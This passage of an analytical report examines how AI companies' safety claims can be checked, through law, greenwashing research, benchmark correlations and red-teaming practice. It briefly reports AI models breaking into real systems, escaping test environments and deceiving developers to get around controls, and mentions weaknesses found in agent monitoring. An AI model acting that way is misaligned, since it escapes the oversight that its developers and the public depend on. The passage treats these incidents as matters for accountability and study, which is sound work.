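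Private groups can use the same California law. In November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders, not damages. The groups must show that they lost money or property because of what the companies did. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can sometimes meet this test by showing that its staff spent time countering the practice it is suing over.

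### Claims to investors

Investors can sue over a misleading statement if it was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would have considered it important. Usually they must also show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, that the investors relied on it, and that it caused their loss. A company can be liable for a material misstatement in a prospectus even if nobody intended it.

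Courts dismiss shareholder suits over company self-praise that is too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. Lawyers call such praise puffery. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), shareholders sued a health insurer after regulators punished it for serious violations in its Medicare business. The shareholders cited a code of ethics that stressed integrity and annual reports that mentioned compliance policies and "significant resources". A federal appeals court ruled for Cigna, calling the code a textbook example of puffery and finding the annual reports too generic to support the suit.

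Massey Energy, a coal company, fared worse after an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people in 2010. Investors sued, alleging that Massey had misled them with repeated assurances about safety and published accident rates that were too low. In 2012 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, and Massey's new owner later settled it for $265 million. The settlement does not prove the allegations, but investors can rely on an accident rate and a court can check it, unlike a general statement about integrity.

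By this standard, Amodei's remark that an obsession with safety was in Anthropic's DNA is almost certainly puffery. A court would be much less likely to dismiss what Anthropic told investors about its pre-release checks for cyberattack risk, because that description is specific.

Many safety claims are opinions, such as "we believe our safeguards are adequate". In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court ruled that an opinion in the documents for a share offering can mislead investors if the company does not hold it, or if the company omits facts about its basis that investors would expect to hear. Omitting one junior employee's disagreement would probably not make the opinion misleading, but omitting a report from the head of testing that the safeguards did not work would be much more likely to.

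### Laws that bind a company to its own framework

SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework (Morrison Foerster, *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation*, 2025). The penalty clause, in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, expressly covers a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The law also bars a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Nobody has to show that a customer or investor relied on the framework, so a clear breach should be easier to prove than deception.

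A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Only the attorney general can seek penalties. An employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger can sue but, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025), can obtain only court orders and legal fees. The fines are small for the largest companies. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1 million on computing and infrastructure about every 13 minutes.

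The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent allegation of a breach in February 2026. OpenAI had treated its GPT-5.3-Codex model as having a "high" capability for hacking. The group said that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were required only if the model could also act on its own for long periods. The dispute shows why escape clauses matter even when a statute makes a framework binding.

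SB 53's reporting rules may not have covered the July break-in. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it presents an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if it meets other conditions, including a significantly higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that the break-in met neither definition. The title page of Bonta's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law, not SB 53, though an unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute. The Unfair Competition Law may also be a greater threat to OpenAI. If a judge counted a million misled users as a million violations, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion, although judges decide how to count violations and can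 award far less.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, so no company can have broken it yet. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to SB 53. It will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and an office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers.

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed it in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but Meta still has to meet the Act's requirements by other means. The safety chapter requires signatories to write a safety framework, report on each covered model before releasing it and tell the Commission's AI Office about serious incidents.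 The Act's rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies under them since August 2026.

A fine of 3% of revenue, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, could be far larger than one under SB 53. But signatories of the code send their full reports to the AI Office and publish only summaries, and only where needed, so outsiders can check less than the Commission can. Neither California nor the Commission had publicly announced a penalty under these rules by early December 2026.

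### Charters and founding missions

OpenAI's Charter, despite its name, is not the legal document that governs the company. A company's public benefit purpose has more legal force because it is in the certificate of incorporation, but few people can enforce it. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, customers and the public cannot sue over how directors balance that purpose against profit. Shareholders can sue only if they hold 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May, 2% was worth about $19 billion, so its stock market listing made a suit far more practical by lowering the threshold to $2 million. Winning would still be hard, because courts generally accept an informed decision by directors without a personal conflict, unless no sensible person could have approved it.

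Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and donated about $38 million, tried to enforce its founding mission in court. He argued that its leaders had taken money for a charity and then turned the charity into a business for private gain. OpenAI denied breaking any promise to him and argued that he had sued too late. After a trial in the spring of 2026, the jury rejected his lawsuit. The result shows how hard it is for a donor to enforce a mission years later, but it does not show that OpenAI has followed its mission, which is a broader question.

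State attorneys general, who oversee charities, obtained more specific promises from OpenAI. The company needed California and Delaware to accept the restructuring it completed in October 2025. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarizing Politico, reports that Bonta signed a binding agreement requiring an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. The committee can stop a release. OpenAI also agreed that its directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding questions of safety and security. These terms are much easier to enforce than a promise to benefit humanity, because each names a body or a decision and the states can go to court over them. Outsiders would still need the committee's records to see whether it has ever stopped a release.

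### How liability changes what companies promise

*Singh v. Cigna* gives companies a reason to be vague. A company's lawyer might replace "we test every model for six weeks" with "we are committed to rigorous testing", which is harder to break but almost useless to a customer. SB 53 limits this vagueness by listing subjects that a framework must cover, including danger thresholds, protection against theft and internal use of models. But developers can still choose how strict their promises are.

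Companies can also keep their legal duties in a separate document. Anthropic did this in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework. It said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy and might go beyond what the law required. A separate document can make a company's legal duties clearer and leave it free to aim higher elsewhere. But if Anthropic broke a promise made only in the voluntary policy, it could argue that it had not breached its SB 53 framework, though the ban on misleading statements would still apply. Staff may also come to treat the legal minimum as the goal.

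Anthropic dropped its pause commitment eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but there is little evidence that the law caused the decision. Anthropic gave other reasons, and it had already put its duties under SB 53 in the separate framework. Fear of lawsuits from future shareholders might have played a part, but nobody has shown that it did.

Liability can also make companies more forthcoming, because they can be held liable for misleading omissions as well as false statements. Anthropic's prospectus includes admissions about incomplete safeguards and break-ins that would be unlikely to appear in an advertisement. The law may therefore produce fewer firm promises and more admissions of risk. The firm promises that remain deserve more weight than before, because a company that gives exact numbers and dates now knows that prosecutors and shareholders can hold it to them.

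## Using the tests developed for greenwashing

Companies were making doubtful claims about the environment long before any made claims about AI safety, and researchers have spent about three decades learning to check those environmental claims. Most of their methods don't require a court or access to the company.

### Poor performance and good publicity

*The Drivers of Greenwashing* (Delmas and Burbano, 2011) defines greenwashing as poor environmental performance combined with positive communication about it, so an accuser has to show both. Neither a polluter that keeps quiet nor a clean company that boasts is greenwashing. Critics of AI companies often show only that a company promotes its safety work, which is not safetywashing if its safeguards are good.

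Greenwashing can start when a polluter begins to advertise itself as green, or when a company that already does so lets its environmental performance slip. The second case is easy to miss because the company's language stays the same. An AI company would do something similar if it kept describing its safety tests in the same words after they had become inadequate for its newer models.

Delmas and Burbano argue that weak regulation is the main driver of greenwashing, though they drew their list of drivers from earlier research and did not measure how much each contributes. The US Federal Trade Commission brought 37 cases over environmental claims from 1990 to 2000, then none until 2009, when it brought five. Customers and investors reward companies that look green, and competitors add pressure. Inside the company, pay incentives, habit and poor communication between departments can all contribute.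 Individual managers also consider decisions in isolation, give too little weight to later costs and expect things to turn out well. Many of these drivers require no intent to deceive, so someone who finds a misleading safety claim should ask who wrote it and what the engineers had told that person.

They also cite a survey by the marketing firm TerraChoice, which found that over 95% of products committed at least one of "seven sins" of greenwashing. The sins include vagueness and lack of proof as well as lying, so a true claim without documentation counts as a sin. An equally broad definition of safetywashing would apply to nearly every AI company, so it would not help tell them apart.

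### Disclosing the harmless part

A company can mislead people with accurate figures by choosing which ones to publish. Marquis and Toffel's *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, an early version of an article they published with Yanhua Zhou in 2016, measures this by taking the share of a company's pollutants that it discloses and subtracting the share of its environmental damage that those pollutants cause. In the paper's example, a railroad produces 27 pollutants and publishes figures for 22 of them, or 0.81 of the total. Those 22 cause only 0.51 of the railroad's environmental damage, so its score for selective disclosure is 0.30. A positive score means that a company mostly hides its harmful pollutants, and a negative score means that it mostly discloses them.

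Marquis and Toffel calculated the score for 4,750 listed companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. Companies that did more damage disclosed less selectively. A company whose environmental performance was one standard deviation worse scored about 0.10 lower, nearly half a standard deviation. This link was stronger in countries with more environmental groups per person and in those with more civil liberties, although neither had a detectable effect by itself. Marquis and Toffel conclude that heavy polluters expect outsiders to watch them and fear getting caught.

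They inferred scrutiny from each company's environmental damage and country rather than observing it directly. The score also cannot distinguish a company that publishes nothing from one that publishes everything, because both get zero. If the explanation is right, the most closely watched AI developers may disclose more representative information than obscure ones.

The same test applies to OpenAI's statement in April 2025 that GPT-4.1 needed no system card because it was not a frontier model. If GPT-4.1 added little danger, its missing card left little risk undisclosed, and counting missing cards would be too harsh on OpenAI. But OpenAI itself judged how much danger the model added. The test matters more for models that companies use only internally. A developer that publishes full cards for nine public models and nothing about a stronger internal one has disclosed 90% of its models but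 perhaps less than half of the risk.

### A program that expelled nobody

The American chemical industry's trade association created a program called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The association required its members to accept ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes prescribed ways to manage pollution but set no limits on it. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company graded itself, no outsider had to check the grades, and by the late 1990s the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

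King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions reports that 3,606 American chemical facilities had to file with the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and branch of the industry.

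Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. In the main analysis, members also improved more slowly than non-members. That gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, so the safer conclusion is that membership did not speed up improvement. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same period, so a member could have truthfully advertised a large reduction that had nothing to do with the program. An AI company that credits its safety policy for an improvement should likewise show that companies without such a policy improved less.

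King and Lenox measured routine emissions because a single company has too few accidents to judge it by. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran later found that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants, so the program may have worked better for safety than for pollution.

The nuclear industry's self-regulation had stronger backing. Its association twice gave the government regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation needs penalties imposed by well-informed outsiders. The chemical industry moved in that direction. In *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002), the industry said it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification. King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business)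 that a federal report credited the research with directly helping to improve Responsible Care.

An AI company's membership of a program means more if the company would lose something by leaving the program or ignoring it. The Seoul agreement included no fine or expulsion for a company such as Mistral that failed to publish its safety framework, so a customer can learn almost nothing from a signature on it. A signature on the EU's Code of Practice deserves more weight, because the AI Act still binds a company that abandons the code.

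### Inspecting companies that volunteer

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had promised the government that they would police themselves. These facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

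These results would make sense if companies that promise under threat mainly want leniency, while those that promise willingly still benefit from being checked. Facilities that volunteered may also have already been better run. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement. For AI, this is a reason to give a new promise less credit if the company has broken earlier ones, at least until an inspector has checked whether the company is keeping it.

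Anthropic's claim that it monitors its internal AI agents does fairly well on this test, because METR, a competent evaluator, attacked some of the monitoring systems and publicly reported the weaknesses it found. But Anthropic had invited METR, whereas the inspectors Short and Toffel studied did not need an invitation.

### From greenwashing to safetywashing

*Safetywashing*, a 2022 post on the online forum LessWrong, proposed its title as a term for misleadingly presenting oneself or one's projects as helping to make AI safe. It compared this to the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spent little on a two-acre butterfly preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. Its AI example was a company that planned to train models to operate every kind of software and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". The writer had not spoken to anyone at the company and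 admitted the judgment might be wrong. A commenter remembered hearing the term among AI ethics researchers in 2018. By January 2023, forum users were also applying the term to companies that publicize a safety team but give it little power.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used statistics to test whether AI models that score well on standard safety tests, or benchmarks, are simply the more capable models. If so, a developer could train a bigger model and present its higher safety score as progress on safety.

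To find out, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, and rescaled each test to have the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of all the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score.

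Finally, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and each safety benchmark. This compares two rankings of the same models, using the formula 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two rankings of five models differ only by a swap of two neighbors, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

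| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages; used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
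| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

More capable models were better at identifying what is right but no more likely to act on it. The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, so the first four benchmarks in the table behave much like further tests of capability. On the last two, more capable models did worse.

A benchmark can be useful despite a high correlation. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions because it knows more is still more truthful, and its users benefit, but its developer cannot present the better score as the result of special safety work. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. The figures are rough because they come from only 26 models. The correlation of 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, could reflect a true value from about 0.3 to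 0.8.

Ren and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind for reporting one half of a bias test called BBQ as a safety metric. In that half, each question includes enough information to answer it, so the score largely measures reading comprehension, and its correlation with capability was 0.77. In the other half, the information is missing and a biased model may fill the gap with a stereotype. That score's correlation with capability was −0.37. Google may have been reporting both halves of a standard test, and the easier half can still reveal a model that answers with a stereotype even when the facts contradict it. But a customer who wants evidence of less bias should look at the half with missing information and compare the score with that of an equally capable model from another developer.

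Some of the same researchers later built a test called MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise says it believes. More capable models were more accurate but not more honest. *Safety Washing* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, uses the term more broadly, to mean that current tests systematically overestimate a model's safety. It describes five ways this can happen and proposes a Safety Washing Index for auditors. This definition doesn't imply that a company is trying to look good, so a high score on the index would be evidence that the company's tests are flawed, not that the company is dishonest. The index is also a rubric, so companies can learn to tailor what they write to its criteria.

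### Saying too little

Some companies do the opposite of greenwashing, called greenhushing, and hide good environmental work because publicity would attract critics. Delmas and Burbano classify such companies as "silent green firms", and they warned that stricter rules could discourage useful environmental claims as well as false ones.

AI companies have a similar reason to keep quiet. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems, and it has since received demands from the Federal Trade Commission for documents on safety incidents. A rival could conclude that disclosing nothing is wiser. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from a company's silence whether it is careful, but a large customer can ask to see test results under a confidentiality agreement. A careful company has much less reason to refuse that request than to avoid public disclosure.

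The European Union's rules for green claims could be turned into good questions for AI companies. A directive adopted in 2024, which applies from September 27, 2026, bans vague environmental claims such as "eco-friendly" unless the company can demonstrate recognized excellent performance. A company that promises future improvements must publish a detailed, realistic plan with measurable, dated targets, and have an independent expert check its progress regularly. A separate proposal, the Green Claims Directive, would have required companies to have claims independently verified before making them. The Commission said in June 2025 that it intended to withdraw that proposal, and negotiations stalled.

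These rules cover environmental claims to consumers, not claims about catastrophic AI risk. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap would meet part of the standard for promises, since it is public and has dated goals. It would fail the requirement for an independent expert because Anthropic grades its own progress.

The 2024 directive also bars companies from advertising a feature as special when the law requires it of every similar product. IESE, a Spanish business school, calls a version of this tactic "It's the law, stupid!" A large AI developer would be doing the same if it cited its published safety framework as proof of unusual care, since California now requires large developers to publish one.

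### No tons of catastrophic risk

King and Lenox could compare companies because factories report their emissions in pounds. Marquis and Toffel could weight pollutants because the research firm Trucost had put a price on the damage from each, such as $31 for a ton of greenhouse gas. There is no agreed unit for the risk that an AI model will help cause a catastrophe. Two experts can give very different probabilities for the same model, and there is no record of such catastrophes to check their estimates against.

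Researchers also disagree about how to weight pollutants, so the contrast is somewhat less sharp than it looks. King and Lenox's toxicity weights correlated at only 0.43 with a newer government scale and 0.13 with a university's. But the researchers were all weighting the same reported pounds of pollutants, and King and Lenox's findings held when they used the university's scale.

Because catastrophic risk has no unit of measurement, an outsider usually cannot establish the "poor performance" half of Delmas and Burbano's definition. An outsider can show that a safety claim lacks support or that a company has disclosed only the reassuring results, but can rarely show that the claim is false. The same companies' environmental claims are easier to check. *AI Greenwashing?* (Potasznik, 2026) compares them with research on the companies' actual environmental impact.

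Dhanorkar (2026), in *Allbirds’ 600% stock surge says a lot about how ‘AI washing’ became...*, argues that sustainability claims became comparable only when companies adopted standard measures, and that mandatory standards came more than 25 years after the first framework. AI companies could start with things they can count, such as how often attackers get past a safeguard or how often a model escapes its test environment. Even these counts need careful interpretation, because a company with weaker monitoring will notice fewer escapes.

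## Telling safety work from safety theater

Nobody can measure the risk from an AI model the way a factory measures its emissions, so companies mostly offer evidence of effort. They say that experts tested the model for weaknesses before launch, publish a system card hundreds of pages long, and point to the committee that approved the release. Any of these activities can reduce risk, satisfy a rule or reassure people, and many do a little of each, which makes them hard to judge.

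### Security theater

The security technologist Bruce Schneier popularized the term "security theater" for measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. In *Beyond Security Theater* (2009), he describes the National Guard troops who stood in American airports with no bullets in their guns in the months after September 11, 2001. Schneier argues that the best defenses against terrorism, such as intelligence and investigation, are largely invisible. Police used ordinary detective work to catch the London plotters who wanted to blow up airliners with liquid explosives, and it would have worked whatever target the plotters had chosen.

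Safety theater is visible safety activity that has little or no effect on risk or on decisions. An AI company's best protections may be hard to see, so the amount of visible safety activity is a poor guide to how well the company controls its risks.

### Safety work and the safety of work

*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes safety work, which is everything an organization does mainly to manage safety, such as audits and risk assessments, from the safety of work, which is the prevention of injury. Prevention is extremely difficult to measure or prove, so organizations produce a lot of visible safety work and present evidence of that instead. Rae and Provan conclude that safety work is primarily a performance, though it may also prevent injuries.

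"Safety Work versus the Safety of Work" (Rae and Provan, 2019) divides safety work into four kinds, all of which AI companies do. Social safety work affirms that safety matters, as a chief executive does in a speech to staff. Demonstrated safety work, such as a system card, gives outsiders evidence of safety. Administrative safety work sets rules and checks that people follow them. Physical safety work changes the conditions that cause harm, for example by blocking dangerous requests or cutting a test environment off from the internet. Speeches, system cards and rules reduce risk only if they lead someone to act differently.

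In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) observed 12 safety professionals for more than 240 hours and saw no work aimed at reducing the risks to workers. The professionals concentrated on social, demonstrated and administrative safety work, and often could not say what a task was for. Twelve people is a small sample, and some of their paperwork may have reduced risks indirectly. An employee of an AI company can easily check for the same problem by asking colleagues on the safety team what would go wrong if they skipped a particular task.

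### Plans that no one could carry out

In *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Lee Clarke calls many plans for nuclear attacks, reactor meltdowns and giant oil spills "fantasy documents", because they had no chance of working but served as symbols of control. One example, from *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, is the Alaskan oil industry's claim that it could deal with a spill of 8.4 million gallons. Its planners expected to recover 62.5% of the oil, with 25% coming from the water and 37.5% from the shore. Clarke would call 20% a success, and he says nobody had ever achieved even that on open water.

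The planners had applied assumptions that hold for a small spill in sheltered water to an enormous one. Government officials approved the plan without asking for realistic tests. BP's later plan for the Gulf of Mexico covered walruses, which do not live there, and named an emergency expert who had been dead for years. After BP's 2010 spill, its chief executive at the time admitted that the company's contingency plans had been inadequate.

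AI companies could make the same mistake about scale. A plan that relies on people reading the records after an incident may work well for a small incident but not for a large one. When METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, they had too much material to read. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Someone assessing a company's plan to shut down a dangerous model should ask whether staff have ever rehearsed it with a model that thousands of customers were using.

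### Asking only what the rule requires

People in a compliance-oriented culture ask what the rule requires and stop once they have done it, while people in a culture that looks for hazards also ask what could go wrong that the rules don't cover. EHS Today, a trade magazine on workplace safety, points out that almost all workers will admit they can obey every rule and still get injured.

California's definition of a reportable incident may not have covered the July break-in. A company focused on compliance could decide that it owed the state no report and end its inquiry, while a company that looks for hazards would search its other test environments for the same weakness. Even a serious search can miss things, as Anthropic's company-wide security effort did when it overlooked the company's evaluations.

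Safety rules matter because they protect people when staff are rushed and give inspectors something to enforce. But they mostly cover known hazards, and a new model may bring unknown ones. AI engineers also get fewer reminders of danger than factory workers, who may lose a hand if they ignore a dangerous machine. The worst harm from a model would probably fall on other people, perhaps years later. To find out whether a company takes hazards seriously when no rule requires it, a journalist could ask staff to name a hazard they raised that no policy covered and to say what happened next.

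### How loosely companies defined red-teaming

In red-teaming, people attack a system to find its flaws. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises, including OpenAI's on GPT-4 and Microsoft's on Bing Chat, and surveyed 104 research papers. It found no agreement on what red-teaming is, who should do it or what should happen afterwards. Two exercises lasted six or seven months before release. In others, members of the public or hired crowdworkers spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some people who were short of time kept attacking the same weakness because it was easy, so harder risks may have gone untested.

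All six exercises found problems, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. This alone doesn't make them theater, because a company can fix a flaw instead of canceling the launch. However, companies often gave few details of their fixes, so outsiders could not tell whether the fixes worked. Feffer and colleagues also note that a company's own team may never recommend blocking its product, while outsiders who might recommend it usually lack the power to block it.

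*Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* concludes that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every risk verges on "security theater". But the paper does not dismiss the practice, since every exercise it examined revealed harmful behavior that more systematic tests seemed to have missed.

### What has changed since 2024

Red-teaming inside companies is still hard to observe. Much of it happens in confidential settings, according to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), which is based on interviews with 22 practitioners. Microsoft's account of its own work, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current efforts are effective. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analyzed 75 public documents from three AI companies. The companies cited internal committees and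 red-teaming as ways of governing risk, but left it unclear who would be accountable if something went wrong. Because the study covers only public documents, it cannot show how the committees worked in practice.

Under certain conditions, the EU's Code of Practice now calls for independent assessors to test AI models, and Charnock and colleagues report that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on how assessors should test, what they should publish or what companies must do about the results. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most assessors have had little more access than the public and depend on the company's goodwill. An assessor who publishes a harsh report may worry about being refused access to the next model.

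METR's experience with Anthropic shows how much access can vary within a year. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1, released in September, and relied mainly on information from Anthropic.

Anthropic gave METR extensive nonpublic data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. But METR was free to disclose the redactions and publish its main conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but disagreed with the company about its early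 warning threshold for automated research, which METR thought the models had plausibly crossed. An evaluator whose only job was to reassure the public would be unlikely to publish that disagreement.

### Four questions to ask

The first test of a safety activity is whether its result could have stopped the launch. If nobody can describe such a result, the activity may still help the company improve the model, but it is not a check on the release. The safety researchers Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for activities that provide assurance even when it is unwarranted. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how AI companies argue that a model is safe, draws on their work.

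It also helps to ask whether managers had decided to launch before the test ended. Launches take preparation, so a booked venue proves little. A message telling the testers that the date will not move is much stronger evidence.

The remaining questions are who could overrule the people responsible for safety, and whether their work has ever changed a product. One release approved without changes means little, because a good model should pass. If a committee has approved 30 releases without changing any, it probably has little influence, although staff may have fixed the problems before the committee met.

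| Activity | Evidence that it affects decisions | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | A dated list of findings, with fixes and retests | The number of testers or hours |
| System card | A result that the company had said would change the release | More pages or more tests |
| Safety committee | A release it delayed, changed or refused | A list of distinguished members |
| Outside testing | A published disagreement with the company | A mention in the system card |

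Some safety benchmarks mainly track a model's general ability, and more tests of that kind can add very little evidence about safety. For outside testing, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) raises further questions about who controls testers' access, how long it lasts, and whether they can publish and repeat their work.

### Applying the questions to a system card

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 with a joint system card on November 9, 2026. It is unclear from the biological tests whether any result could have stopped the launch. In one exercise, teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 on difficult research tasks. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed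 with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the next biological threshold, but complained that outsiders could not tell what score would have counted as crossing it. Expert judgment may be better than a fixed score when tests are ambiguous, but it is easier to sway under pressure.

The dates are more reassuring, because METR (2026) wrote its observations for the card on September 23, 47 days before the launch, which gave Anthropic time to act on them. But METR had tested an early version of the model, and the dates do not show when Anthropic decided to release it.

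METR worked under an unpaid agreement and could not overrule Anthropic. It drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated research. He cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. METR also thought the model probably could not fully automate that research. Both assessments can be right, because a model can greatly speed up research without replacing all the researchers.

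The best evidence that safety work mattered is its effect on the product. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two products use the same underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone, with strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Organizations doing biomedical or cybersecurity work have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic's concern about misuse therefore changed what most customers can buy, even if nobody outside the company knows what would have made it cancel the release.

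### Warnings of danger as advertising

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers and investors that the model is extremely powerful. Critics made this charge in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, citing its ability to find and exploit software flaws. A critic quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* said the announcement "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders could not evaluate the model.

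That objection was fair at first, but it weakened as others tested the model. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found the model an improvement on earlier ones in a field that was already improving fast. Quinn, writing for the technology site DIGIT, stressed that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

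Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and separated two skills that the announcement had treated as one. One is writing exploits, or turning known flaws into working attacks. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test this skill, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

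The evidence on finding new flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits, so they may just have searched much harder. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools, but Mozilla considered it as good as elite human researchers. Epoch AI concluded that the model's hacking abilities "aren't just 'hype'", though it could not confirm a big jump in every skill.

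Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, put the chance of exaggeration at 50/50, after critics called his video on Mythos alarmist. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argued that the model was roughly on trend for its size and date but had still reached a dangerous level. The distinction is useful because steady progress can become dangerous without a sudden jump.

The evidence on capabilities cannot show why Anthropic issued the warning. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has said that the company used a "veneer of safety" to market itself while neglecting the ordinary harms of current chatbots. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport is at least as hostile, but he thinks the staff's warnings of extinction are sincere. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could stop work on their riskiest agents and lose almost no revenue, but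 that they continue for ideological reasons.

Warnings can also cost a company sales. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that access to both models stopped on June 12, three days after their launch, because of a US export-control directive. If officials acted because they believed the models were dangerous, Anthropic's statements may have contributed. A warning can be true, sincere and good for business at once, so checking the specific claim and what the company gave up because of it is more productive than arguing about motives.

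### In defense of ritual

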